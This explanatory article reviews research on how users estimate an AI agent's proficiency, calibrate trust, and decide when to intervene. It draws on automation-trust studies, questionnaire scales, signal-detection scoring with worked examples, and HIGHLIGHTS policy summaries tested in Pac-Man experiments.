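# How users judge an AI agent's proficiency and when they should intervene

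## What is a user judging when judging an agent?

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out a sequence of actions towards a goal, with some freedom from step-by-step instruction. Examples include a program that plays a video game, a robot that clears a table, a car that steers itself on a motorway, and a language model that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Users rarely know exactly how good an agent is, so they form an estimate from what they have seen, read or heard. They use this estimate to decide what to delegate, how closely to watch, and when to intervene. An *intervention* is any act by which a user stops, corrects, refuses or takes over from the agent.

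Researchers studied how people judge automation in aircraft, process plants and cars long before language models existed. Their vocabulary is useful, but people apply it loosely. In *Trust in automated vehicles*, a review of work on self-driving features, Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) complain that researchers often use "trust" and "reliance" interchangeably, although trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour.

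An agent's *policy* is the rule, usually learned, by which it picks an action in each situation. Users cannot practically inspect this rule. They see actions and outcomes only in the situations that happen to come up, and have to guess how the agent would perform in others. *Actual proficiency* is how well the agent performs over a stated range of tasks, measured independently of anyone's opinion. *Perceived proficiency* is a user's estimate of how well the agent performs.

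### Three users of one coding agent

Suppose a coding agent succeeds on 98% of routine steps, such as renaming a function or adding a test, and on 70% of database migrations. A migration changes the structure of a database and has to carry the existing data across intact. One step in ten is a migration, so the overall success rate is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.952, or 95.2%. Over 1,000 steps the expected failures fall like this:

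| Kind of step | Steps | Success rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 98% | 18 |
| Migration | 100 | 70% | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 95.2% | 48 |

Users A and B both correctly estimate that the agent succeeds about 95% of the time, but only B knows that the failures are concentrated in migrations. B has an *understanding of limitations*, which is knowledge of the situations where the agent is likely to fail, rather than of how often it fails overall.

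A and B rate the agent alike but should act differently. Suppose each has time to check 100 of the 1,000 steps. A has no reason to prefer one step to another, so A checks 100 at random and finds about five failures. B checks the migrations and finds about 30. Whether B should do the migrations by hand instead depends on how much harm a failed migration would do and how much B's time is worth.

The average also depends on the mix of work. If A moves to a project where half the steps are migrations, the same agent will succeed on only 84% of steps. A will still expect 95% and won't know why the results have got worse. B can calculate the new figure in advance.

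*Calibration* is the match between a user's belief or reliance and the agent's actual proficiency. A's belief is well calibrated for the work as a whole but badly calibrated for migrations, where A expects about 5 failures in 100 and gets 30. On routine steps, A expects slightly more failures than occur. So it makes little sense to ask whether a user is calibrated without specifying the tasks. Walker and colleagues make the same point about drivers, whose trust may fit some road situations but not others, especially unfamiliar ones.

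User C knows everything B knows but still will not delegate, because the data belong to a client. *Trust* is a user's willingness to depend on the agent when something is at stake, so C trusts the agent less than B does, even though their beliefs are the same. A reliable way to undo a bad migration might persuade C to delegate, but more test results would not, because C already believes the existing ones.

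*Reliance* is what the user does: delegating, accepting an action, or leaving the agent alone. It usually follows trust, but not always. A programmer with a deadline in an hour may let the agent run a migration despite being uncomfortable about it. An operator may trust a controller but leave it off because switching it on takes longer than doing the job by hand.

### Misuse, disuse and the older research on automation

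These distinctions come from human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) reviewed studies of automation and described three ways people and automation fit together badly. *Misuse* is overreliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting or underusing automation, and they traced much of it to false alarms. Designers often cause this problem by setting an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the dangerous condition is, so most alarms are false and operators start to ignore them. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who have to work around it.

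Misuse and disuse are both failures of reliance. User A misuses the agent by letting migrations through unchecked because its average is 95%. If another user saw one migration go wrong and then refused to let the agent even rename a function, that would be disuse, because the agent gets such steps right 98 times in 100.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, asked why people behave this way. They describe pilots who trusted an autopilot and did not take manual control even as it flew their Airbus A320 into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after a navigation fault, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. By contrast, some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain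 and the person is vulnerable. By "agent" they mean automation or another person acting on someone's behalf, so the term covers more than AI agents.

They use a model from social psychology in which beliefs about the automation shape this attitude, the attitude contributes to an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Other factors also influence this process, such as workload, perceived risk and the user's confidence in doing the job unaided. Operators who trust themselves more than the system tend to prefer manual control.

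User C is a borderline case under this scheme. Lee and See treat perceived risk as a separate influence, so B and C could have the same attitude towards the agent and differ only in what they intend to do about it. Others include the willingness to accept risk in trust itself, as Mayer, Davis and Schoorman did in 1995 in a definition that Lee and See describe as the most widely used. By that definition, C trusts the agent less than B does. The difference matters when comparing studies, because a questionnaire about attitudes and a question about willingness to delegate could rank B and C differently. A proficiency rating would not distinguish them under either definition.

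Lee and See also gave terms for how well trust fits the automation. *Calibration* is the overall match between trust and the system's capability. Trust above that capability is *overtrust*, and trust below it is *distrust*. *Resolution* is how finely trust separates levels of capability. A user who trusts an agent that succeeds 70% of the time about as much as one that succeeds 98% of the time has poor resolution. *Functional specificity* is the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions and modes instead of the whole system. B has this and A lacks it. *Temporal specificity* is the degree to which trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment. A user who treats an agent the same after an update has made it better or worse has little temporal specificity.

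Lee and See name three kinds of information that trust can be based on: performance, process and purpose. For the coding agent, performance would be its record on past steps. Process would be how it goes about a migration, for instance whether it tries the change on a copy of the database first. Purpose would be what its developers built it to do. A new user has no record to go on and may start from purpose alone, trusting the agent with migrations because the product description mentions databases. Experience is supposed to correct this, but Lee and See point out that distrust can prevent the correction, because people who do not trust a system do not use it and so see little of what it can do. C has delegated nothing to the agent and so will learn nothing more about it at first hand.

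Using an agent a lot does not guarantee the right experience either. Walker and colleagues argue that researchers should measure a driver's experience by the number of different situations encountered, not by hours or kilometres. In a road study they describe, 15 first-time users of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, read the manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their reported trust rose steeply after the first session and levelled off after the fifth, while limitations they had read about but never met on the road tended to drop out of their understanding of the system. The same could easily happen with the coding agent. Someone who watches ten randomly chosen steps has about a 35% chance of seeing no migration, and about a 74% chance of seeing no migration fail.

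A user's readiness to intervene is also distinct from their trust in the agent. In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, an analysis of cars that converse and reason about goals, Feng (2026) imagines a car asking its driver to pause a film and look ahead as it approaches roadworks. The driver glances up and says "I'm ready", which could express confidence in the car, a wish to be cooperative, or an actual ability to take the wheel. A driver can willingly delegate to the car but be unable to resume control, or distrust the car but be able to drive it.

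### One trust, or one for each capability?

User B has to judge two capabilities separately, and whether people generally do this is an open question. *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez et al., 2022) illustrates the question with a car. When the adaptive cruise control fails, a driver may lose trust in only that component, or in the car's other automated systems as well. The paper calls these strategies component-specific and system-wide trust.

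Studies disagree on whether users judge automated aids separately or as one system. Lee and See cite process-control experiments from the 1990s in which a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. In Keller and Rice's *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2009), 36 participants did a tracking task in a simulated drone mission while monitoring two gauges, each with an automated aid of different reliability. They appeared to merge the two aids into a single judgement of how reliable the whole system was. In contrast, one unreliable drone in a group did not significantly reduce experienced fighter pilots' trust in the reliable ones, according to *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*, a PsyPost news report. The pilots' expertise may explain why they differed from Keller and Rice's participants, though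 the tasks differed too.

Presentation probably also affects whether users judge an agent's components separately. Lee and See thought that functional specificity depends on the information operators receive and on their goals. Lopez et al. had 82 people run a simulated smart home with four automated components, one of which dropped from 100% to 60% reliability halfway through. Some participants used one voice assistant for the whole house, and others used four. Participants with one assistant changed their trust in every component, including the three that still worked perfectly.

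Work on robots suggests that a single number describes trust poorly. *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2018) studied people's trust in a Fetch robot doing household tasks and in a simulated self-driving car that drove and parked. It then built models in which trust varies with the task, so that what a person sees on one task shifts their trust on others to differing degrees. These models predicted trust better than the prevailing models did, both on new tasks and for new people. Some carry-over between tasks is reasonable, since a robot that picks up a glass cleanly can probably pick up a cup. It becomes a problem when the tasks require largely unrelated capabilities.

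Feng's concern is a case of this kind. A conversational agent in a car can recommend a route, explain a hazard and help with a change of control, using the same voice and a memory of earlier exchanges. This makes it harder for the driver to tell these capabilities apart. A driver might value the route advice and still refuse to let the car attempt a difficult manoeuvre. But good advice might also make the driver more confident in the agent's driving, even though it is no evidence of how well the agent drives. After a driving error, a good conversation could even lead the driver to accept the agent again before its driving has improved.

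No experiment has yet tested this argument. Feng describes the spread of confidence from advice to driving as "a mechanism to investigate, rather than an established consequence of fluency". Lee and See similarly warned in 2004 that conversational speech could lead people to attribute human characteristics to automation and so expect the wrong things of it.

The nearest experimental result comes from *The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014), which tested 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some used a self-driving car, and some used the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a female gender and a recorded human voice. Near the end, another vehicle hit the participant's car in a practically unavoidable collision. People in the car with the voice stayed calmer than people in the identical car without it, by about two thirds of a standard deviation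 on a combined measure of heart rate and visible startle. Their self-reported trust was not significantly higher. Human-like cues can evidently change how people react to a car even when its driving is the same, but a smaller startle is weak evidence that people would hand over a difficult manoeuvre. The recordings also could not hold a conversation, so the study did not test the effect of conversational skill.

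*ChatGPT on the Road* (2025) studied a real conversational system, an in-vehicle agent based on ChatGPT. Participants preferred this agent and rated it more favourably on competence and on the emotional side of trust. But they also tested whether it knew what it was talking about, and its human-like conversation was not enough to establish strong trust straight away.

Feng proposes varying the quality of a car's advice and the quality of its driving separately, while keeping the presentation comparable. The simplest version would have four groups, one for each combination of good or bad advice and good or bad driving. If drivers who received good advice delegated more or watched the road less than drivers whose car drove equally well but advised badly, confidence in the advice would have spread to the driving. Feng regards later delegation, monitoring and responses to the car's limitations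 as stronger evidence than favourable ratings, but leaves open that a single estimate of trust may predict drivers' choices well enough. Feng discusses only cars, but a coding agent that explains a database clearly and then migrates it badly would put its user in much the same position.

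## How do studies measure what users believe?

Researchers can ask users what they believe or infer it from what they do. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2022) calls these explicit and implicit measures. Explicit measures can target a specific belief, but the work usually has to stop while the user answers. Implicit measures don't interrupt the work, but they depend on an assumption about how the user reasons. For example, a programmer who lets a coding agent run a database migration may expect it to succeed, or may not be watching.

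### Ratings and trust questionnaires

The simplest explicit measure is a rating of capability, such as "How good is this agent at database work, from 1 to 7?" The answer is hard to check, because no particular success rate corresponds to a 6. Norton and colleagues define a robot's proficiency by how likely it is to accomplish a task, how fully, in what time, under what range of conditions, and by what standard. The rating question leaves much of this open, so participants who fill in the details differently may give different ratings even if they agree about the agent.

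Asking users how many of the next 100 migrations will succeed avoids most of these problems, and researchers can compare the answer with the agent's actual proficiency. But a high estimate does not show that the user knows where the agent fails. Users A and B would give the same figure for every kind of step.

Trust questionnaires combine users' ratings of several statements into one score. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998; journal version 2000) introduced the most widely used one. Users rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system", and seven are positive, such as "The system is dependable" and "I can trust the system".

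Jian and colleagues based their trust scale on how people use words, whereas earlier researchers had based their questions on theories of trust. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English helped to narrow down a list of words, and 120 students then rated how closely each remaining word related to trust or distrust. Other participants compared 30 of the words in pairs for similarity. The researchers grouped similar words and wrote a statement for each group. For example, they wrote "The system is reliable" for a group that contained "reliability" and "honesty" but also "friendship" and "love". The participants did not rate a system they had used, and the researchers end their report by calling for experiments to check the scale against what operators do when automation gets worse.

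A high score on this scale does not show that the user thinks the agent is good at its job, or that the agent is actually good at it. One of the 12 statements is "I am familiar with the system". A programmer who has learned over months that an agent is bad could fully agree with that. If researchers average the 12 answers, changing the answer to this statement alone from 1 to 7 raises the score by half a point. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, also found that the original scale skews towards positive ratings. A score above the midpoint is therefore weak evidence of trust, but researchers can still reasonably compare groups who answered the same version.

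Averaging also assumes that distrust is the opposite of trust. Jian and colleagues thought so because their participants' ratings of words for trust and for distrust correlated at −0.95. Answers about actual systems fit this assumption less well. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) used a German version of the scale and found a correlation of only −0.6 between the trust and distrust items. User B might reasonably be confident in the coding agent because of its routine work and wary of it because of its migrations. An average would put B in the middle, along with users who have no strong opinion.

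Twelve statements are too many to put to someone every few minutes, so *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) cut the scale to three, which cover the user's confidence in the system, its reliability, and whether the user can trust it. It tested the short version on 362 people in the United States, who read descriptions of a virtual assistant that performed well or badly, or that acted with more or less integrity. People rated the better assistant higher on both the short and the full scale, and their scores on both predicted whether they said they would follow its recommendations.

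However, those people never used the assistant, and the study acknowledges that intentions are not behaviour. They also answered questions about their intentions, such as whether they would follow the system's recommendation, right after rating their trust. Some of the agreement between their trust ratings and their intentions may come from asking nearly the same thing twice. A high score on the short scale shows that someone feels favourably towards a system, but not that they would give it a real task or know when not to.

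The short version of the scale makes it easier to measure trust repeatedly, as Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues recommend in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). They observed that the trust scales they reviewed measure trust once, after the experiment, as if it were fixed. But a user may start out sceptical, come to trust a system, and lose that trust after one strange error. A single score at the end could not distinguish this user from one whose opinion never changed.

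### Satisfaction with an explanation

Hoffman and colleagues also developed a widely used scale for *explanation satisfaction*, which they define as the degree to which users feel they understand the system being explained. Its eight statements include that the explanation has sufficient detail, seems complete, and "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust" the software.

The 2018 paper's evidence for the scale is thin. Thirty-five people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers judged whether each proposed statement was relevant, and the paper dropped one that many found confusing. The remaining statements were consistent with one another (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86, where 1 is the maximum). Eight students and junior researchers then used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. Good explanations averaged 42.75 and bad ones 30.00, but with so few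 raters this large gap was only marginally significant. The bad explanations were sparse and contained both irrelevant details and errors, so the test does not show whether raters would mark down an explanation that was fluent but wrong.

High satisfaction does not show that the user understands the agent. Hoffman and colleagues note that people overestimate how well they understand complex systems. Someone who agrees that an explanation lets them judge when to trust the software is claiming an ability that only a test can confirm. In one study of an agent in a grid world, a simple environment made of squares, users' satisfaction did not match their accuracy.

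### Predictions, choices and stakes

One test is to ask users what the agent will do next. Hoffman and colleagues consider this a quick way to examine a user's *mental model*, their understanding of how the system works. They recommend asking for a confidence rating and a reason with each prediction, and having a clear rationale for which cases to include. The choice of cases matters because if an agent does the same thing in nine cases out of ten, a participant who always predicts that action will score 90% without understanding how the agent works. Hoffman and colleagues suggest testing both typical and atypical situations.

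Even a high score on difficult cases does not show that the user can tell good actions from bad ones. A programmer might correctly predict that the agent will change the live database without testing the change on a copy first, but see nothing wrong with that.

Other studies show participants two agents and ask which is better. This is easier than estimating a success rate, and researchers can compare participants' accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing. But a participant can pick the better agent without knowing how good it is, or whether either is good enough to use. The correct answer can also depend on the mix of work. Suppose a second coding agent succeeds on 94% of routine steps and 90% of migrations. If one step in ten is a migration, its overall success rate is 93.6%, below the original agent's 95.2%. If half the steps are migrations, its rate is 92%, above the original agent's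 84%. A participant who picks the "wrong" agent may be assuming a different mix of steps.

Researchers can also offer participants a bonus if a task succeeds and let them choose whether to do it themselves or leave it to the agent. Someone who only wants to maximise their expected bonus will choose the agent when they think it is more likely to succeed than they are, so choosing it does not show that they rate it highly. A novice who gives the agent a 70% chance of success and themselves 60% will choose the agent, while an expert who gives it 90% and themselves 95% will not, although the expert rates the agent higher. Attitudes to risk and effort also affect the choice, since some people will give up a little expected money to avoid doing the task. To isolate the participant's opinion of the agent, researchers could replace the participant's own attempt with a lottery of known odds and find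 the odds at which the participant switches.

### Measuring whether a robot's warning got through

An agent that reports on its own ability creates further things to measure, because the user can misunderstand the report or draw the wrong conclusion from it. Norton and colleagues organise these measures around a cycle of four stages. Their example is a robot that collects screws and bolts in bins for a person who builds gearboxes:

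1. The robot assesses its own proficiency and has low confidence that it can pick up a bin of screws.
2. The robot communicates this by telling the person that it will probably drop the bin.
3. The person processes the message and shows how well they understand it, here by asking why the robot's confidence is low.
4. The robot perceives the person's intentions, values and assessments. It takes the question as a reason to explain in more detail, which returns the cycle to the second stage.

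Norton and colleagues divide human understanding into perceiving the message, comprehending it, and projecting what will happen next. *Perception clarity* is how accurately the message reached the person. Researchers can measure it by having the person repeat the message, as pilots do with messages from air traffic controllers. But a person can repeat a message perfectly without knowing what it means for the task.

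*Expectations* is a measure of how accurately someone can predict future outcomes. In one study that Norton and colleagues describe, researchers twice froze a simulation in which each participant operated several drones, and asked which way the drones would go next. *Projection clarity* is how easily someone can form an expectation, whether or not it is right. A robot that gives a confident but wrong assessment of its own ability could produce high projection clarity and wrong expectations in the same user. A study that reports only how sure users feel could therefore make a harmful message look good.

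Norton and colleagues also count what the person does in response to the robot's message. *Command changes* alter the robot's actions or goals, and *environment changes* alter its surroundings to make the task easier. Neither count measures whether the changes help. In one of their examples, a person might stand a screw upright so that the robot can grasp it, even though the screw is too big for the gripper. They acknowledge that some of their metrics still lack robust experimental validation.

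### Scoring interventions

The most direct way to test whether people know when to intervene is to let them do it, either live or by marking the points in a recording where they would take over. Records of real use can also give crude measures, such as how often users step in (intervention intensity) and how often they then give control back to the agent (handback rate). To score users' decisions about when to intervene, researchers need to know which of the agent's actions were faulty.

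Suppose user D watches an agent take 200 actions, of which 40 are faulty and 160 are sound. D stops 12 of the faulty actions and 6 of the sound ones. The *hit rate* H is the share of faulty actions that D stops, and the *false-alarm rate* F is the share of sound actions that D stops:

H = 12 / 40 = 30%

F = 6 / 160 = 3.75%

Accuracy is the share of all 200 decisions that were right. D was right to stop 12 actions and right to leave 154 alone:

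Accuracy = (12 + 154) / 200 = 83%

Someone who never intervened would be right about all 160 sound actions and score 80%. D scored 83%, only three points higher, and let 28 of the 40 faults through.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise, separates the ability to tell faulty actions from sound ones from the willingness to act. It assumes that every action gives the user some impression of how wrong it looks. Faulty actions look worse on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap. The user intervenes when the impression passes a threshold. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, on the assumption that both sets of impressions follow normal distributions with the same spread:

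d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal distribution. For D:

d′ = z(0.30) − z(0.0375) = −0.52 − (−1.78) ≈ 1.26

A d′ of zero would mean that D stopped faulty and sound actions at the same rate. D can tell them apart to some extent but has a high threshold, and so rarely steps in. User E has nearly the same sensitivity and a lower threshold:

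| User | Faulty actions stopped | Sound actions stopped | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervenes | 0 of 40 | 0 of 160 | 80% | not defined |
| D | 12 of 40 | 6 of 160 | 83% | 1.26 |
| E | 26 of 40 | 32 of 160 | 77% | 1.23 |

E is less accurate than someone who never intervenes, but E's decisions do less harm if missing a fault is ten times as harmful as stopping a sound action. Never intervening then causes 400 units of harm, D's decisions cause 286, and E's cause 172. Whether a user has set their threshold sensibly depends on how harmful each kind of error is, so we can't infer it from a high d′ or high accuracy.

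Accuracy is even more misleading when faults are rare. If p is the share of actions that are faulty, then:

Accuracy = pH + (1 − p)(1 − F)

Suppose that only 2% of actions are faulty, and D's hit and false-alarm rates stay the same. D's accuracy rises to 94.9%, but someone who never intervenes now scores 98%. D scores below that person whenever fewer than one action in nine is faulty. D still recognises faults as well as before, but there are now many more sound actions on which D can intervene by mistake.

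These figures also need a margin of error. With 40 faulty and 160 sound actions, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.8 for D's d′, so the tiny difference between D and E could easily be due to chance.

### When the proxy points the wrong way

Most of these measures are cheaper than watching people do real work, and researchers often hope they predict how that work would go. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this in two online experiments with US adults on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants saw 24 pictures of meals and answered questions about whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, also gave answers. It made single judgements and did not carry out sequences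 of actions, so the results may not apply to agents.

For half of the pictures, the AI's explanations showed four other meals it had classed as similar, and for the other half they listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Either kind of explanation could reveal a mistake. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

In the first experiment, 183 people did a *proxy task*, a simplified substitute for the real one. They saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 people did the real task of judging the food themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with both kinds of explanation, 19 saw recommendations without explanations, and 18 had no AI.

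| Measure | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Real task: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Real task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People doing the proxy task trusted the AI more when it showed similar meals, and 62% said they would prefer that version. People doing the real task trusted it more when it listed ingredients, and 63% preferred that version. But the ingredient lists made them worse at spotting the AI's errors, so a designer who relied on their trust ratings would have chosen the version that let more errors through. Prediction scores from the proxy task showed no difference between the two versions.

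Overall accuracy on the real task would not have shown much difference between the explanations either. Because the AI was right three quarters of the time, the 15-point difference on its errors shrinks to between one and two points overall, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the explanations. Explanations in general raised accuracy from 68% to 74%, but the AI alone would have scored 75%.

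Buçinca and colleagues think that attention explains the reversal. People predicting the AI's answer have to study its explanation, while people judging food can accept the recommendation without doing so. They also had 11 people, mostly graduate students, do the real task while thinking aloud. Eight of them preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. Talking through each decision may have made them pay more attention to the explanations, which would mean that thinking aloud, a common study method, changes how people use a system.

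The evidence for the reversal is fairly good, though the effects on trust are small. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost identical set-ups and got the same main results. It is less certain that attention explains the reversal, because they did not vary attention directly and the two experiments also differed in pay ($2 against $5). The results compare average ratings of two designs, so one person's trust rating could still help predict how that person will perform. Buçinca and colleagues still consider trust ratings a valuable complement to measures of performance.

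Researchers still use questionnaires. *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) keeps measures of satisfaction and trust alongside measures of users' understanding and the joint performance of person and AI. This is compatible with the warning as long as studies also measure performance.

### Participants, pay and the missing answer key

Many of these studies used students or online workers who had little reason to care about the system. Their responses are adequate for testing whether a questionnaire is consistent, but they are much weaker evidence about a programmer who has used the same agent for months, knows the project and will have to fix the agent's mistakes.

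The sample of situations matters as much as the sample of people. Buçinca and colleagues made their AI wrong on six of 24 pictures, so participants had several errors to find in about ten minutes. The coding agent that succeeds on 95.2% of steps would make about one mistake in 24 steps on average. In 200 steps it would make about ten, so catching one more would raise a user's hit rate by about ten percentage points. Researchers can add faults to get better estimates, but seeing frequent faults may make participants more vigilant than they would be at work.

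How participants are paid can also distort their behaviour. All participants in the two food experiments received a fixed amount, so they lost no money by accepting a bad recommendation. Paying for each correct decision may not be better, because when faults are rare, the easiest way to be right most of the time is to leave the agent alone. A bonus scheme would need to penalise missed faults and needless stops in proportion to the harm they do in real work, and even then it could not reproduce user C's reluctance to risk a client's data.

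For an agent doing open-ended work, the hardest problem is deciding which actions were faulty. The food pictures had known fat contents, but if a programmer asks an agent to tidy up some code, many results could be acceptable, and experts may disagree about which are. A step can also look harmless until a later step depends on it. If a user stops an action, nobody sees whether it would have failed. Researchers can let a copy of the agent continue in an isolated environment, or plant faults whose consequences they know, though planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones.

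Small changes in the answer key can have a large effect on d′. Suppose a second reviewer decides that three of the six sound actions D stopped were actually faulty. D now has 15 hits out of 43 and 3 false alarms out of 157, and d′ rises from 1.26 to 1.68, although D has done nothing differently.

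## Can a short summary of behaviour show which agent is better?

Users don't have time to watch an agent in every kind of situation. A passenger in a self-driving car may sit in traffic for an hour and learn almost nothing about how it drives. Someone therefore has to choose what users see. A *policy summary* is a small selection of clips, or a short text, meant to convey how an agent behaves in general.

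### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses its clips

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) proposed showing users the agent's most *important states*. A state is important if the choice of action there makes a large difference to the outcome. For a car, the choice at a motorway exit is important because missing the exit can mean a long detour, while the choice between two city streets is unimportant if both lead to the destination in about the same time.

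The method uses numbers that many agents already compute. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards, such as points in a game. Many such agents keep an estimate, written Q(s, a), of the future reward they will collect if they take action a in state s and then follow their policy. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst action:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

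The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Run the agent in a simulator. Amir and Amir used 50 runs.
2. Calculate the importance of each state the agent reaches.
3. Add the state to the summary if there is still room. If the summary is full, add the state only if it is more important than the least important one already there, which it replaces.
4. Save the surrounding moments as a clip, so that the viewer can follow what is happening. Each clip in the study covered 40 states, ten of them after the important one.
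5. After adding a clip, let 50 states pass before considering another, so that clips do not overlap.

At the end, the user watches whatever is left in the summary, which in the study was five clips.

Suppose an agent playing Pac-Man passes through the four states below, in order, and the summary can show only two of them. The numbers are invented, and the example ignores the gap between clips.

| State | Best action | Second best | Worst action | Importance |
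|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: empty corridor | 52 | 51 | 50 | 2 |
| B: one ghost close by, two ways out | 60 | 57 | 5 | 55 |
| C: two ghosts close by, one way out | 58 | 12 | 8 | 50 |
| D: power pellet within reach | 90 | 52 | 50 | 40 |

HIGHLIGHTS first stores A and B. It then replaces A with C, which is more important, and leaves out D, which is less important than both B and C. The user sees two escapes from ghosts but doesn't learn whether the agent goes after power pellets, which briefly let Pac-Man eat the ghosts.

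Amir and Amir designed a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, to avoid this kind of repetition. It compares each new state with the most similar state in the summary and replaces the old state if the new one is more important. In the example, it also starts with A and B. C resembles B but is less important, so the variant drops C. D resembles A, since neither has a ghost nearby, but is more important, so D replaces A. The user now sees one escape and one power pellet. How well this works depends on how the designers measure similarity.

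### The Pac-Man experiments

To test whether such clips help people choose between agents, Amir and Amir trained three versions of an agent that plays Ms. Pac-Man, for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average, so each comparison had a correct answer. They compared HIGHLIGHTS with two simpler ways of choosing five clips. The "First" clips came from the start of play, as if the user had watched until running out of time. The "Random" clips came from anywhere in the agent's play, so they mostly showed common situations.

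The first experiment had 40 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk. They watched summaries of two agents side by side, with the score hidden, and chose which agent should play on their behalf. Each correct choice earned them ten cents. Every participant compared all three pairs of agents under all three methods.

With HIGHLIGHTS, people's odds of picking the better agent were about 12 times as high as with First and 2.4 times as high as with Random. Multiplying the odds by 2.4 would raise a 50% chance of being right to about 70%. The advantage over Random was significant only for the pair of agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games.

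The First summaries were particularly misleading when participants compared the 200-game and 2,000-game agents, although this pair differed most in skill. Participants often described the stronger agent's play as risky, and Amir and Amir suspect that this agent took more risks early in the game. Anyone who judges an agent by its first few minutes could make the same mistake.

A second experiment, with 48 new participants, replaced First with the diverse variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The odds of a correct choice were 3.1 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with Random, and 5.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Participants did significantly better with the diverse clips than with the basic ones only when comparing the two weakest agents, which were the hardest to tell apart. Some of that difference may be due to chance, because people did worse on this pair with the basic clips than they had in the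 first experiment, but it remained significant when Amir and Amir pooled the basic method's results from both experiments.

Participants' confidence did not reliably indicate whether they were right. In the second experiment, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with Random but were no more confident. They were more confident with the diverse clips than with the basic ones for two pairs of agents, but significantly more accurate for only one of those pairs. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers don't know what a summary leaves out, so they may believe that a poor one has shown them enough.

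Participants also rated which summary of the same agent was more helpful, on a scale where 4 was neutral and 7 most favoured HIGHLIGHTS. In the first experiment, the median rating was 6 when HIGHLIGHTS was compared with First and 5 when it was compared with Random. But the preference was significant only for the strongest agent, which could both escape ghosts and lure them towards a power pellet, so good clips had more skills to show.

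### Adding what the agent pays attention to

The simple Pac-Man agents of 2018 calculated action values from seven features of the game. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested HIGHLIGHTS-DIV on agents controlled by deep neural networks, which worked from the pixels on the screen. They also tested whether *saliency maps* would help. These overlays, green in this study, mark the parts of the image that contributed most to the agent's decision.

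Huber and colleagues first had to redefine importance as the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions. Their version of the game had nine actions, and some were practically interchangeable, such as "left" and "up-left". The agents had hardly tried some actions during training, so the lowest action value could be arbitrary.

This changes which clips a user sees. In the invented example, the importance of the four states becomes 1, 3, 46 and 38, so a summary of two would contain C and D. State B scores only 3 because Pac-Man has two almost equally good ways to escape, even though running into the ghost would be a disaster. The original formula measures how much the agent would lose by making its worst move, while the new one measures the least it would lose by making any move other than its best.

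The three agents differed in what they learned to pursue. One earned the normal game points, one earned reward only for power pellets, and one lost extra points whenever a ghost caught it. Huber and colleagues recruited 133 people on Mechanical Turk and divided them into four groups. Two groups saw important states and two saw likely states, which the researchers drew at random from play. One group of each kind also saw saliency maps. Each person compared three pairs of agents. Their average accuracy was:

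| Clips | Without saliency maps | With saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Likely states | 54% | 65% |
| Important states | 70% | 71% |

Without maps, people who saw likely states did barely better than guessing, and people who saw important states did significantly better than those who saw likely states. With maps, the advantage of important states shrank to six percentage points and was no longer significant. The maps may have helped people who saw likely states, but that improvement was not quite significant (p = 0.062).

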